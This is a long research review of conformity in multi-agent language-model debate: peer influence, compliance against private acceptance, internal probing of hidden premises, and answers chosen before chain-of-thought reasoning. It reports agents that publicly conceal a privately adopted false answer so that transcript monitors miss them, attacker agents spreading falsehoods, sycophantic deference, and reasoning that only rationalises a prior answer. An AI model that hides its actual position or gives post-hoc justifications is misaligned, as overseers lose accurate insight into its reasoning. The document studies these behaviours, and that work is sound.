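Hao and colleagues' main experiment used 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Five GPT-4o agents answered each question separately and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of these lacked later data, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under the three conditions described earlier (alone, with bare answers, and with reasons), starting from its initial answer each time.

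| Response | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing bare answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held firm in both of those runs, but took a peer's answer after seeing reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |
| Other patterns | 143 | – | – | – |

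When agents were asked again with no peers present, 37% of their answers changed. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw only what the others had chosen. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Without the no-peer control, they would have counted 2,141 such changes, more than twice as many.

The count of 960 could still be too low or too high. It leaves out agents that changed their answers when alone, some of which may also have followed their peers in the other run. It may also include agents that kept their answers alone only by chance, since GPT-4o gives varying answers even to identical requests. On the science questions, separate first attempts disagreed 22.4% of the time. Each agent had only one run alone, and a second would have shown how many of the 960 would have changed their answers without peer influence.

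Strict conformity led to 349 corrections and 295 new errors. In another 316 cases, the agent swapped one wrong answer for another. Agents that changed their answers only after reading reasons made 146 corrections and 166 new errors, so a change that looks like updating doesn't necessarily improve the answer. These agents had already resisted the bare answers, though, so they aren't typical readers of arguments.

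Other models changed their answers at very different rates when asked again alone. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer (47.8%) when it saw its peers' answers, perhaps because they stabilized its own. Subtracting its rate alone from its rate with peers gives a peer influence of minus 26 points, which hides the cases where Qwen3-Plus switched to a peer's answer. It did so in 169 of the roughly 440 cases where it had kept its answer when alone. Tracking each agent across conditions reveals these switches.

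### Better individual answers, the same vote

| | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Asked again alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| With peers' bare answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| With peers' answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than reflection, and the majority vote was no more accurate. Debate did change some majority votes, but compared with reflection, it corrected 107 and made another 107 wrong.

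Individual accuracy can rise without making the majority vote more accurate. Suppose three of five agents are right and the other two adopt their answer. Individual accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority was already right, so anyone who uses only the group's answer gains nothing.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found similar results with smaller models. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on two collections of hard questions. Debate scored below reflection in all six comparisons, though in two of them the difference could easily be due to chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reflection.

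In another control, agents received other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% on the arithmetic questions this way, higher than when it received reasoning about the problem it was solving. The unrelated solutions may have taught it useful methods, so this isn't a comparison with pure noise. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute debate's gain over a single answer to peers checking each other's work.

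### How many peers were right

Counts of corrections and errors depend heavily on what the peers happened to believe, because an agent can't copy a right answer that none of its peers has. Among Hao and colleagues' agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when asked again alone, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority.

To vary this directly, Hao and colleagues showed each of 250 such agents four constructed sets of bare answers and kept everything else the same.

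| Correct answers among four peers | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

This is good evidence that peers' answers cause changes, because the same agents faced the same questions each time. A lone correct peer had little effect. In the first two rows, three peers gave the same wrong answer, and changing the fourth peer's answer from wrong to right added only 8.4 points.

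The result was more encouraging when agents were evenly split, with the right answer winning 61% of the time. If they had only counted votes, it should have won no more than about half the time. GPT-4o seems to have had some ability to recognise the right answer once it appeared in the prompt, even though it hadn't chosen it at first.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers, without explanations. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were mixed and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected by less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

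The mixed group makes this difference look larger than it is. Three of its members gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Because the right answer was already ahead, correct peers had less room to help and wrong peers had more room to do harm. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder.

Hao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adjusting for how many peers backed the agent's own answer. When peers shared only their answers, about 33% of wrong agents with a correct peer switched to the right answer, while about 24% of correct agents switched to a wrong one. So GPT-4o wasn't easier to mislead than to correct, at least when a peer had the correct answer.

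### Peers or repeated text

A reflection control removes both the peers and everything they wrote. If an agent then changes its answer less often, the difference could come from the presence of other agents or from seeing an answer repeated. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated these causes by taking questions that six small models had answered correctly, inserting some text, and asking again.

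| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the statements had no speaker, and attributing them to numbered people made the effect slightly smaller. When the repeated answer was an option that didn't exist, models abandoned only 15.2% of their correct answers, so repetition alone wasn't enough, and the text had to name an answer the model could choose.

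Agents that show strict conformity may therefore be moving towards an answer because it takes up much of the prompt, rather than because other agents hold it. In that case, hiding the peers' identities wouldn't help much. However, Hu and Qu tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters, and their main test used the wrong option that the model itself found most plausible. With a randomly chosen wrong option, models abandoned 60.7% of their right answers, slightly fewer than in the main test. A model might also reasonably treat an unattributed statement as evidence that someone had checked the answer.

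In another test, Hao and colleagues kept a single peer's wrong answer fixed and changed only the text that came with it. The figures below show how often each model chose that answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with vague text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
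| Answer with plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o already looked easy to mislead, so the differences between rows are more useful than the levels, which aren't typical. Vague reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to follow its peer, but the effect nearly disappeared in a repeat with different materials. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to follow a peer that gave vague reasoning than one that gave none. All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when the reasoning addressed the question.

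The content of the arguments can therefore affect the answer, as the definition of updating requires. All of these arguments were wrong, so the result doesn't show that good arguments prevail. The specific reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer than the vague text, which may explain part of its effect.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues studied when a debating agent settles on its new answer. They used three open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Three copies of one model debated each question for three rounds, and the reflection control also ran for three rounds.

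Batra and colleagues tested what an agent would answer before it had reasoned. They stopped it just after it had read the round's message, added the opening of a final answer to the text, and checked which option the model gave the highest probability. They did this for responses in which the agent went on to change its answer, and they excluded questions with numerical answers.

| New answer already readable | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
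|---|---|---|---|
| In debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| In reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

In debate, about half to two thirds of the new answers were already set before the agent wrote any reasoning, though the reasoning would have appeared to lead to those answers. The written reasoning may have affected the rest.

When agents kept their own answers after reading peers, those answers were still readable 97% to 99% of the time, so the test isn't just picking up whichever answer the agent read last. Some difference between debate and reflection is also to be expected, because a debating agent can find its new answer in a peer's message, while an agent on its own has to work one out.

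A further check makes the low reflection figures harder to interpret. When Batra and colleagues inserted Qwen's reasoning about a different question before the forced answer, the reflection figure rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, and the debate figure fell to 52.6%. With neutral filler of the same length, the original gap remained. A model that has to answer immediately may tend to repeat its last answer, and unrelated reasoning may make this less likely. If so, part of the gap between debate and reflection comes from the way the test forces an answer.

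An early decision can still be a response to the arguments the agent has just read. Batra and colleagues tested this by showing agents only part of each message. On Qwen, seeing peers' bare answers multiplied the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own by about 1.8. Peers' reasoning, with the final answer line removed, multiplied the odds by about 3.7. Reasoning also had more influence than bare answers on Gemma, and on moral questions it had more influence in all three models.

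So agents often seem to decide while reading arguments rather than while writing them. The comparison somewhat favours reasoning, because reasoning is longer than a bare answer and usually gives the answer away even without its last line. In the gem puzzle, anyone who reads A's working up to the final addition knows that A will say 595.

### Three agents and one opinion

Batra and colleagues found that debate was 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the initial answers for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points and could have been due to chance. These figures cover only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer. Including the other questions would have produced a gain of about three points, but only because agents failed to give a readable answer more often in the first round than in later ones.

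The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer rose by more. It was higher after debate than after reflection by 3.1 points for Qwen (9.8% against 6.6%, with the difference calculated before rounding), 7.4 points for Llama (19.2% against 11.8%) and 3.6 points for Gemma.

The effective number of independent voters, which *TRACE* approximates for correlated agents, also describes how much their agreement is worth as confirmation. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be its chance of being right. The average score of $n$ independent agents has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. For three agents whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is $p(1-p)(1+2\rho)/3$. Setting the two equal gives

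$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Three agents are equivalent to $3/1.8$, or about 1.7, independent agents when $\rho$ is 0.4, and to $3/2.8$, or about 1.07, when it is 0.9. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a vote among three independent agents is right 78% of the time. In the model of correlated votes in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), this falls to 72% when $\rho$ is 0.4 and to 70%, no better than one agent, when it is 0.9.

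Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that agents with correlation $\rho$ are never equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent agents, however large the group. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

After three rounds of debate, Batra and colleagues' groups were worth 1.07 independent voters for all three models, compared with 1.27 to 1.62 after reflection. Some of the correlation between agents' answers comes from question difficulty rather than communication, because agents tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, adjusts for difficulty before measuring how much the judges depend on one another. To address the same problem, Batra and colleagues also analyzed only the questions on which the agents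 had initially disagreed. On those questions, after twelve rounds, debating groups were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters and reflecting groups 1.70 to 2.10.

A low count of independent voters doesn't by itself mean that debate failed. Three agents that argue their way to the right answer on 95% of questions, and to the same wrong answer on the rest, are very accurate, but they are perfectly correlated and count as one voter. Because they can no longer confirm each other's answers, someone who needs confirmation should keep the answers the agents gave before reading each other's.

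The agreement that debate adds may also be less reliable than the agreement agents reach alone. After twelve rounds on 600 questions, the Qwen agents agreed on 99.3% of questions in debate and 83.6% in reflection. They agreed on a wrong answer 13.7% of the time in debate and 8.8% in reflection. Roughly a third of the extra agreement was therefore on wrong answers, compared with about a tenth of the agreement in reflection. This is only an estimate, because the error rates come from the subset of questions with a reference answer. Still, the result is consistent with debate mostly settling questions that the agents find difficult.

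### When it makes sense to follow the majority

When groups began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, Qwen groups kept the first majority's answer 76% of the time, Llama groups 73% and Gemma groups 83%. One could compare these results with Kalven and Zeisel's juries. But keeping the majority's answer doesn't prove that a group merely ratified its early verdict, because a sensible agent would often side with the majority.

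Suppose a question has two possible answers, each agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. C disagrees with A and B. The odds that A and B are right are

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \;:\; 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 7 : 3$$

C should switch even without reading their reasons. But if A and B always make the same mistakes, their two votes count as one. The odds become $0.7 \times 0.3$ to $0.3 \times 0.7$, which is even, so C has no reason to switch. Copies of one model fall somewhere between these extremes, so deferring to them makes some sense, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

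Models also seem to defer more on questions they answer inconsistently. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same questions many times to measure how consistent their answers were, then had a user suggest a different answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 gave way 5.5% of the time when its answers had all been the same and 21.9% when they had varied. The suggestions were always wrong and came from a user rather than a peer, but if sycophancy alone explained the deference, the model would give way equally often in both cases.

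Hao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. On disputed questions, GPT-4o agents that had the right answer and only one peer who agreed switched to a wrong answer 42% of the time. A separate test used questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, whether or not its copies had disagreed. Hao and colleagues invented four peers, three with a wrong answer and one with the right answer, and GPT-4o abandoned its answer only 5% of the time. Most of those questions were probably easy for it, and the invented wrong answers may have been less convincing than mistakes that real copies make.

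Agents also pay attention to how reliable a peer is. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, describing a peer's record on similar questions as strong rather than poor influenced agents more than describing the peer as a professor rather than a member of the public. All three models gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description. This is roughly consistent with both Kelly's litmus-paper comparison and the odds above.

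In 17% to 27% of the two-to-one splits that became unanimous, the group ended on an answer other than the majority's. If agents only counted votes, a lone dissenter would never overturn the other two. Some of these reversals may have come from agents changing their answers at random, but in others the dissenter may have had the better argument.

The evidence that debate ratifies early verdicts is strongest when the first majority is wrong. In those cases, Qwen and Llama groups both ended unanimous on the majority's wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% and 43% respectively after reflection. Debate brought dissenters over to the wrong majority more often than reflection did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if arguments regularly exposed mistakes.

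Part of the trouble may be that the agents were copies of the same model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, while teams of copies overturned 42.9%. A different model can supply a correct method that the copies all lack, and its errors are less likely to match theirs. A vote among nine independent answers from one model did at least as well as three rounds of debate among three copies.

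Telling agents to resist the majority doesn't solve this. Hao and colleagues identified the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to change only if they could find a concrete reason. Those agents made fewer harmful switches but also fewer helpful ones. They got no better at telling which peers were right, and their accuracy didn't measurably improve.

### What small models leave open

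Batra and colleagues tested models with only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Hao and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o, which is now old. Both groups used fixed sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, and Hao and colleagues allowed only one exchange. A current model that can run code or look up a source during a debate might catch a peer's mistake that these agents could only guess at.

Using a larger model may not by itself make agents more independent. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's preliminary test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, agents adopted the most common peer answer 95.4% of the time, more often than with any of the smaller models. The higher rate isn't necessarily worse, because a more capable model's majority answer is more likely to be right.

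Larger models also differ too much for one to represent the others. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. Seven frontier models abandoned the right answer at rates ranging from 17.5% to 97.3%. This measures resistance to a single bad argument, not behaviour in a debate where some peers may be right.

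The finding about early decisions is especially hard to extend to closed models. Batra and colleagues had to interrupt the models and read their probabilities for each option, which they could do because the models were open. No one has tested whether the most capable closed models also choose their new answers while reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning.

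## When stated agreement and underlying position come apart

Researchers who count changed answers, with or without a reflection control, assume that an agent's stated answer is its position. But an agent could repeat its peers' answer while other evidence suggests it still holds its original one, or endorse a peer's argument without changing its answer. People do this too, like the jurors who went along with verdicts they privately rejected. Researchers can look for this gap in AI agents by asking an agent questions its peers don't see, or by examining the model's internal activity.

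### Compliance and acceptance

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch sat one real participant among actors and asked everyone to judge the length of lines. On most trials, the actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer. On average, about 35% of participants followed them, according to *The power of social influence*, a later replication. Some of these participants told Asch afterwards that they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. Others had concluded that they must be misjudging the lines.

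Social psychologists distinguish compliance from acceptance. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) defines compliance as agreeing with the group in public without changing one's own view, and acceptance as adopting the group's view as one's own. Herbert Kelman's 1958 definition, which the online resource TheoryHub quotes, adds that a person complies in the hope of "a favourable reaction" from others. That motive is hard to apply to a language model, but anyone can compare what an agent says in public and in private.

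The usual test is to let people answer privately after hearing the group. When Asch did this, conformity fell from 43% of trials to 12.5%. People under no pressure made errors about 1% of the time. So most of the conformity was compliance, but some was acceptance. These figures come from different groups of people, but Sowden and colleagues tested the same 21 women in both conditions. The women judged shades of grey on a 100-point scale after actors had given answers about 15 points off. The actors' errors shifted the answers by 4.3 points when the women spoke aloud and by 1.5 when they typed privately.

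People can come to accept a group's answer without updating on an argument. Asch's actors gave no reasons for their answers, so even the participants who came to believe them were conforming in the sense used here. Asking participants privately can show whether they believe the group's answer or only said they did, but not whether an argument changed their minds.

### Agreement that follows the tone

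Qian had two or three agents debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues, none of which has an agreed answer. Before each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction (look for common ground), a hostile one (stress-test every position) or no instruction about tone. It then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, chose one of the survey's options and explained its position. The other agents saw only the reply.

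Qian measured the results in five layers:

- **A:** how much agreement the agent reports.
- **B:** how much agreement its reply expresses, as judged by another model that sees neither the agent's rating nor the tone instruction.
- **C:** whether its option or main conclusion changes from one turn to the next.
- **D:** how strongly it supports its option and its earlier reasoning, measured from the model's probabilities.
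- **E:** whether its last position differs from its initial one.

The first and last layers gave very different pictures. These are the results for two-agent debates:

| Models | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Option changed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 7.8% |
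| Different developers' models | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 5.5% |

With three-agent debates included, strong agreement ranged from 70.7% to 96.3% under friendly instructions and from 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet the chosen option stayed the same from start to finish in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The text of the replies mostly matched the agents' ratings, so the tone of the instructions had changed both what the agents wrote and the ratings they gave.

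An agent can agree with a peer's message without agreeing with the peer about the question, so this isn't necessarily compliance. In one debate, Terra and Inkling, a model from another developer, both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university education is a human right. Inkling conceded the point, rated itself as only leaning towards agreement, and kept its answer, which neither model had any reason to change. Many other agents probably began with the same option as their peers, which would help to explain why so few switched.

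Agreement is a better sign of a changed position when it follows a challenge. When an agent replied with strong agreement to a peer who leaned towards disagreement, it switched options every time in debates between models from the same developer, and 55% of the time in mixed debates. Each of these groups contained only 16 to 20 turns. The prompt also required agents to make their choice consistent with their reply, so an agent that wrote that it was persuaded practically had to switch.

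The results also don't rule out an effect of tone on positions. Each debate could mix tones, and Qian didn't compare final options by tone. A debate that stayed hostile might change more answers than one that stayed friendly.

### Weaker support for the same conclusion

Layer D can detect changes that leave the chosen option intact. Qian applied it to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each model read its own earlier explanation and rated it from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), once after a peer's argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length. If $p(k)$ is the probability of rating $k$, the effect of the argument is

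$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p_{\text{argument}}(k) - \sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p_{\text{filler}}(k)$$

In exchanges where both agents leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's rating averaged 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Its most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases after a peer pushed back, but in only one of 87 after a peer strongly agreed. Inkling's ratings barely moved. The average probability of the option each model had already chosen stayed above 90%.

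Qwen could therefore keep its conclusion while supporting the reasons behind it less strongly. This may be updating, since the filler controls for the extra text. But filler expresses no disagreement, so a peer that wrote only "I disagree" might have lowered the rating just as much.

Qian also secretly told some agents to oppose whatever they had just read. Strong agreement among the agents that replied to them fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but changes in their chosen option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Assigning a devil's advocate to make a debate more thorough may therefore increase disagreement with little effect on the answers.

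Even when a model switches its answer, which is rare, its view may not have changed much. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, Terra first chose "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that most people would take the question to be about same-sex relationships, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra had defended those relationships all along, so the argument changed how Terra read the question more than it changed Terra's view.

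### Similar wording

If agents' expressions of agreement depend so heavily on tone, a measure based on wording alone is unlikely to reveal their positions. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, used such a measure. Two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, one told to reason from evidence and the other from values, debated 362 topics from a forum where people invite others to change their views. A program converted each agent's final statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Reza then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists $u$ and $v$:

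$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, which Reza interprets as a strong tendency to seek consensus.

But two statements about the same subject usually have similar embeddings, even if one contradicts the other. "The agency should be abolished" and "the agency should not be abolished" share nearly all their words. In three debates that Reza describes in detail, similarity was already between 0.72 and 0.86 after the first round. The debate about film critics is Reza's example of polarisation, yet its final similarity was still 0.77. The 0.88 figure is hard to interpret without scores for pairs of statements known to conflict.

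Even identical final statements don't show how the agents reached them. One agent may have persuaded the other, copied its phrasing, or moved towards a compromise that neither would choose alone.

Reza also had two contrarian agents debate under a moderator who was either neutral or told to build consensus. The consensus builder made the agents' final statements more similar, but their reported confidence in their arguments stayed at about 0.78. Reza concludes that the moderator changed the outcome without changing how the agents reasoned. The confidence scores can't establish that, because an agent could change its mind completely and be just as confident in its new argument.

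### An unstated middle step

Ni and Zou looked for the reverse of Qian's separation, where an agent changes its stated answer but something underlying that answer stays the same. They used questions with an unstated middle step, which they call the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, an agent has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent first answered alone, and they kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without reasons, and no one mentioned Spain at any point.

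Just as the agent was about to answer again, Ni and Zou looked for the bridge in the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, and the last list determines the next word. The "logit lens" treats the list from an earlier layer as if it were the last one and ranks the words it would favour. The "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, first adjusts for how that layer usually affects the last one. For the list $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the word scores are

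$$W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) \quad\text{and}\quad W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

for the logit lens and the J-lens respectively. Here $W$ turns a list into word scores, and $J_\ell$ is the average effect of small changes at layer $\ell$ on the last layer.

Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 of the model's at least 128,000 tokens, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means Spain appeared in the top 100 no more often than, say, Norway. The table gives J-lens scores for agents that gave in, first with their own earlier answer visible and then with it replaced by "(answer submitted)".

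| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the earlier answer visible, agents in three of the four models gave in but still represented their original bridge. The logit lens found little of the bridge in the same layers, with scores of at most 0.06. Llama's score of 0.03 passed the registered test but was negligible. When Ni and Zou hid the earlier answer, the bridge was readable in all four models.

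The signal is weaker than the table may suggest. If the bridge has to rank in the top 10, the small Qwen model's score with its answer visible falls to 0.12, and the other models' scores fall to zero. Ni and Zou also had to change their rule for choosing layers because the first one didn't work for every model. They recorded the changes before running the tests. The Sagrada Familia example isn't typical, because only 14 agents, all running the larger Qwen model, gave in on questions about capitals. Most of the evidence comes from questions about other facts, such as the country where someone was born, for which the bridge is the city of birth.

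Some of their tests failed. They had first tried to read the agent's preferred answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents to report a particular letter regardless of their own answer. The method didn't rank the agent's own letter first in any of the 1,000 cases, so it couldn't detect even a gap the researchers had created. They also predicted that the bridge would be easier to read in agents that had answered earlier, with that answer hidden, than in agents that had never answered, but this held only for Gemma.

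### What an agent's own earlier answer does

On questions it had answered correctly alone, the small Qwen model gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. Its resistance depended almost entirely on seeing the answer. This is stronger evidence of anchoring than the inertia estimates for GPT-4.1, but the effect isn't general, since Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

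Qian found something similar in the option probabilities. When Qwen3.8-27B had read only the question, it assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. By its first debate turn, with its initial answer in view, that probability rose to 93.0%. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer rather than to the debate.

This makes it important for debate designers to decide whether agents see their previous answers. Agents that see them and hold firm against a wrong majority may have recognised the majority's mistake, or they may only be repeating what they said before.

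### Whether a represented premise is a belief

Ni and Zou say that their results don't show that an agent believes its original premise. One reason for caution is that, in the experiment with hidden answers, agents represented the bridge even when they had never answered the question before, so they could have worked it out from the question alone. An agent that gave in might therefore not be holding on to an old view. The question itself may lead it to represent Spain, even as it answers "Rome" to agree with the others.

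Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.16 to 0.40 in the two Qwen models and Gemma. If representing a premise meant believing it, these agents would seem to hold two incompatible beliefs. The scores are averages, though, and Ni and Zou didn't test whether individual agents represented both bridges at once.

A belief should also affect what an agent does. Ni and Zou tested this by strengthening the original bridge inside agents that had given in. This brought back the original answer in 41% of cases in the small Qwen model, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge, and in 19% compared with 9% in the larger one. Strengthening the bridge had almost no effect in Gemma and none in Llama. The Qwen agents could evidently still get from the bridge to the right answer, but did so only after the intervention. These tests were exploratory, and Ni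 and Zou chose the most effective strength afterwards.

A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the bridge score was 0.25 in the small Qwen model and at most 0.04 in the others. The order contained no evidence about the question, so the agents had no reason to abandon their premise. They may simply not have worked it out. Llama's score of 0.03 under peer pressure is therefore not evidence that its agents were sincerely persuaded.

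Counting internal readings instead of stated answers would not have improved decisions. When three copies of each model debated freely, the most common stated answer after one round was right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The answer favoured by the internal readings was right 69% to 79% of the time, and was less accurate than the most common stated answer for every model.

### False answers that agents don't voice

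Asking an agent privately is simpler, and it can reveal the reverse of compliance, where an agent accepts an answer without saying so to the group. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question separately and hid its reply from the group.

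With three attackers, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. By the end, 60.5% of them gave it privately, compared with 0.6% in groups without an attacker. Agents that still gave the true answer privately rarely complied, endorsing the false one publicly in 2.3% of their turns.

Most of the agents that had privately adopted the false answer ignored the claim in public or hedged, so someone who monitored only the transcript would have missed them. The agents weren't necessarily concealing anything, since they were chatting rather than voting. Their private replies might also have summarised the discussion rather than given their own views. To test this, Huang and colleagues asked the same agents again for their own answer, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same.

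Other experiments do find compliance, but their scenarios are often designed to produce it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) assigned agents private beliefs that opposed a group's norm and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. Average conformity exceeded 80% in six of eight models. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent playing an academic explained off the record that it had "conceded publicly to protect my tenure prospects". The scenario had given it both a view and a reason to hide it. Huang and colleagues' agents had neither an assigned view nor a reason to hide one, which may explain the opposite results.

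Compliance can also turn into acceptance. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes earlier experiments in which people's private opinions moved towards what they had been made to say. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round. After the round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim gave the false answer privately, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. The agents that endorsed it may already have been unsure of the true answer, so a fair test would have to assign some agents to endorse the claim and others to reject it.

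## Whether a model reasoning alone has already chosen its answer

Batra and colleagues' agents often had a new answer ready once they had read their peers, before writing any reasoning. A model that works alone may also have an answer ready when it starts to write. Pre-commitment here means that researchers can read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it has written its reasoning. Some of them go further and argue that the reasoning is then a rationalisation:

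1. Researchers can read the final answer before the reasoning starts.
2. Altering the internal signal that carries this answer alters the answer the model gives.
3. The model's written reasoning then supports the altered answer.
4. So the answer comes first, and the reasoning only justifies it.

If this is right, self-deliberation merely ratifies an early verdict.

The suspicion that a model chooses its answer before it writes out its reasoning predates the current methods for testing it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that biasing cues in a prompt could change a model's answer even though its explanation never mentioned them. That same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted models' reasoning and found that the models often still gave the same answer. Both groups altered only text, whereas newer experiments also measure and alter what happens inside the model.

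### Reading the answer early

To look for pre-commitment, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they built each probe as follows:

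1. Record the model's internal activity at the final colon, as a list of numbers, for 500 questions.
2. Let the model reason and answer, then sort the lists by whether it answered yes or no.
3. Average the lists in each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction $w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$.
4. For a new question, measure how closely the model's activity at the colon points along $w$.

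Cox and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a question the model will answer yes above one it will answer no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the range across the five models. The last two columns show how often a model changed a correct answer when they replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis and when they edited the reasoning to imply the opposite answer.

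| Question | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning, in points | Changed without reasoning | Changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
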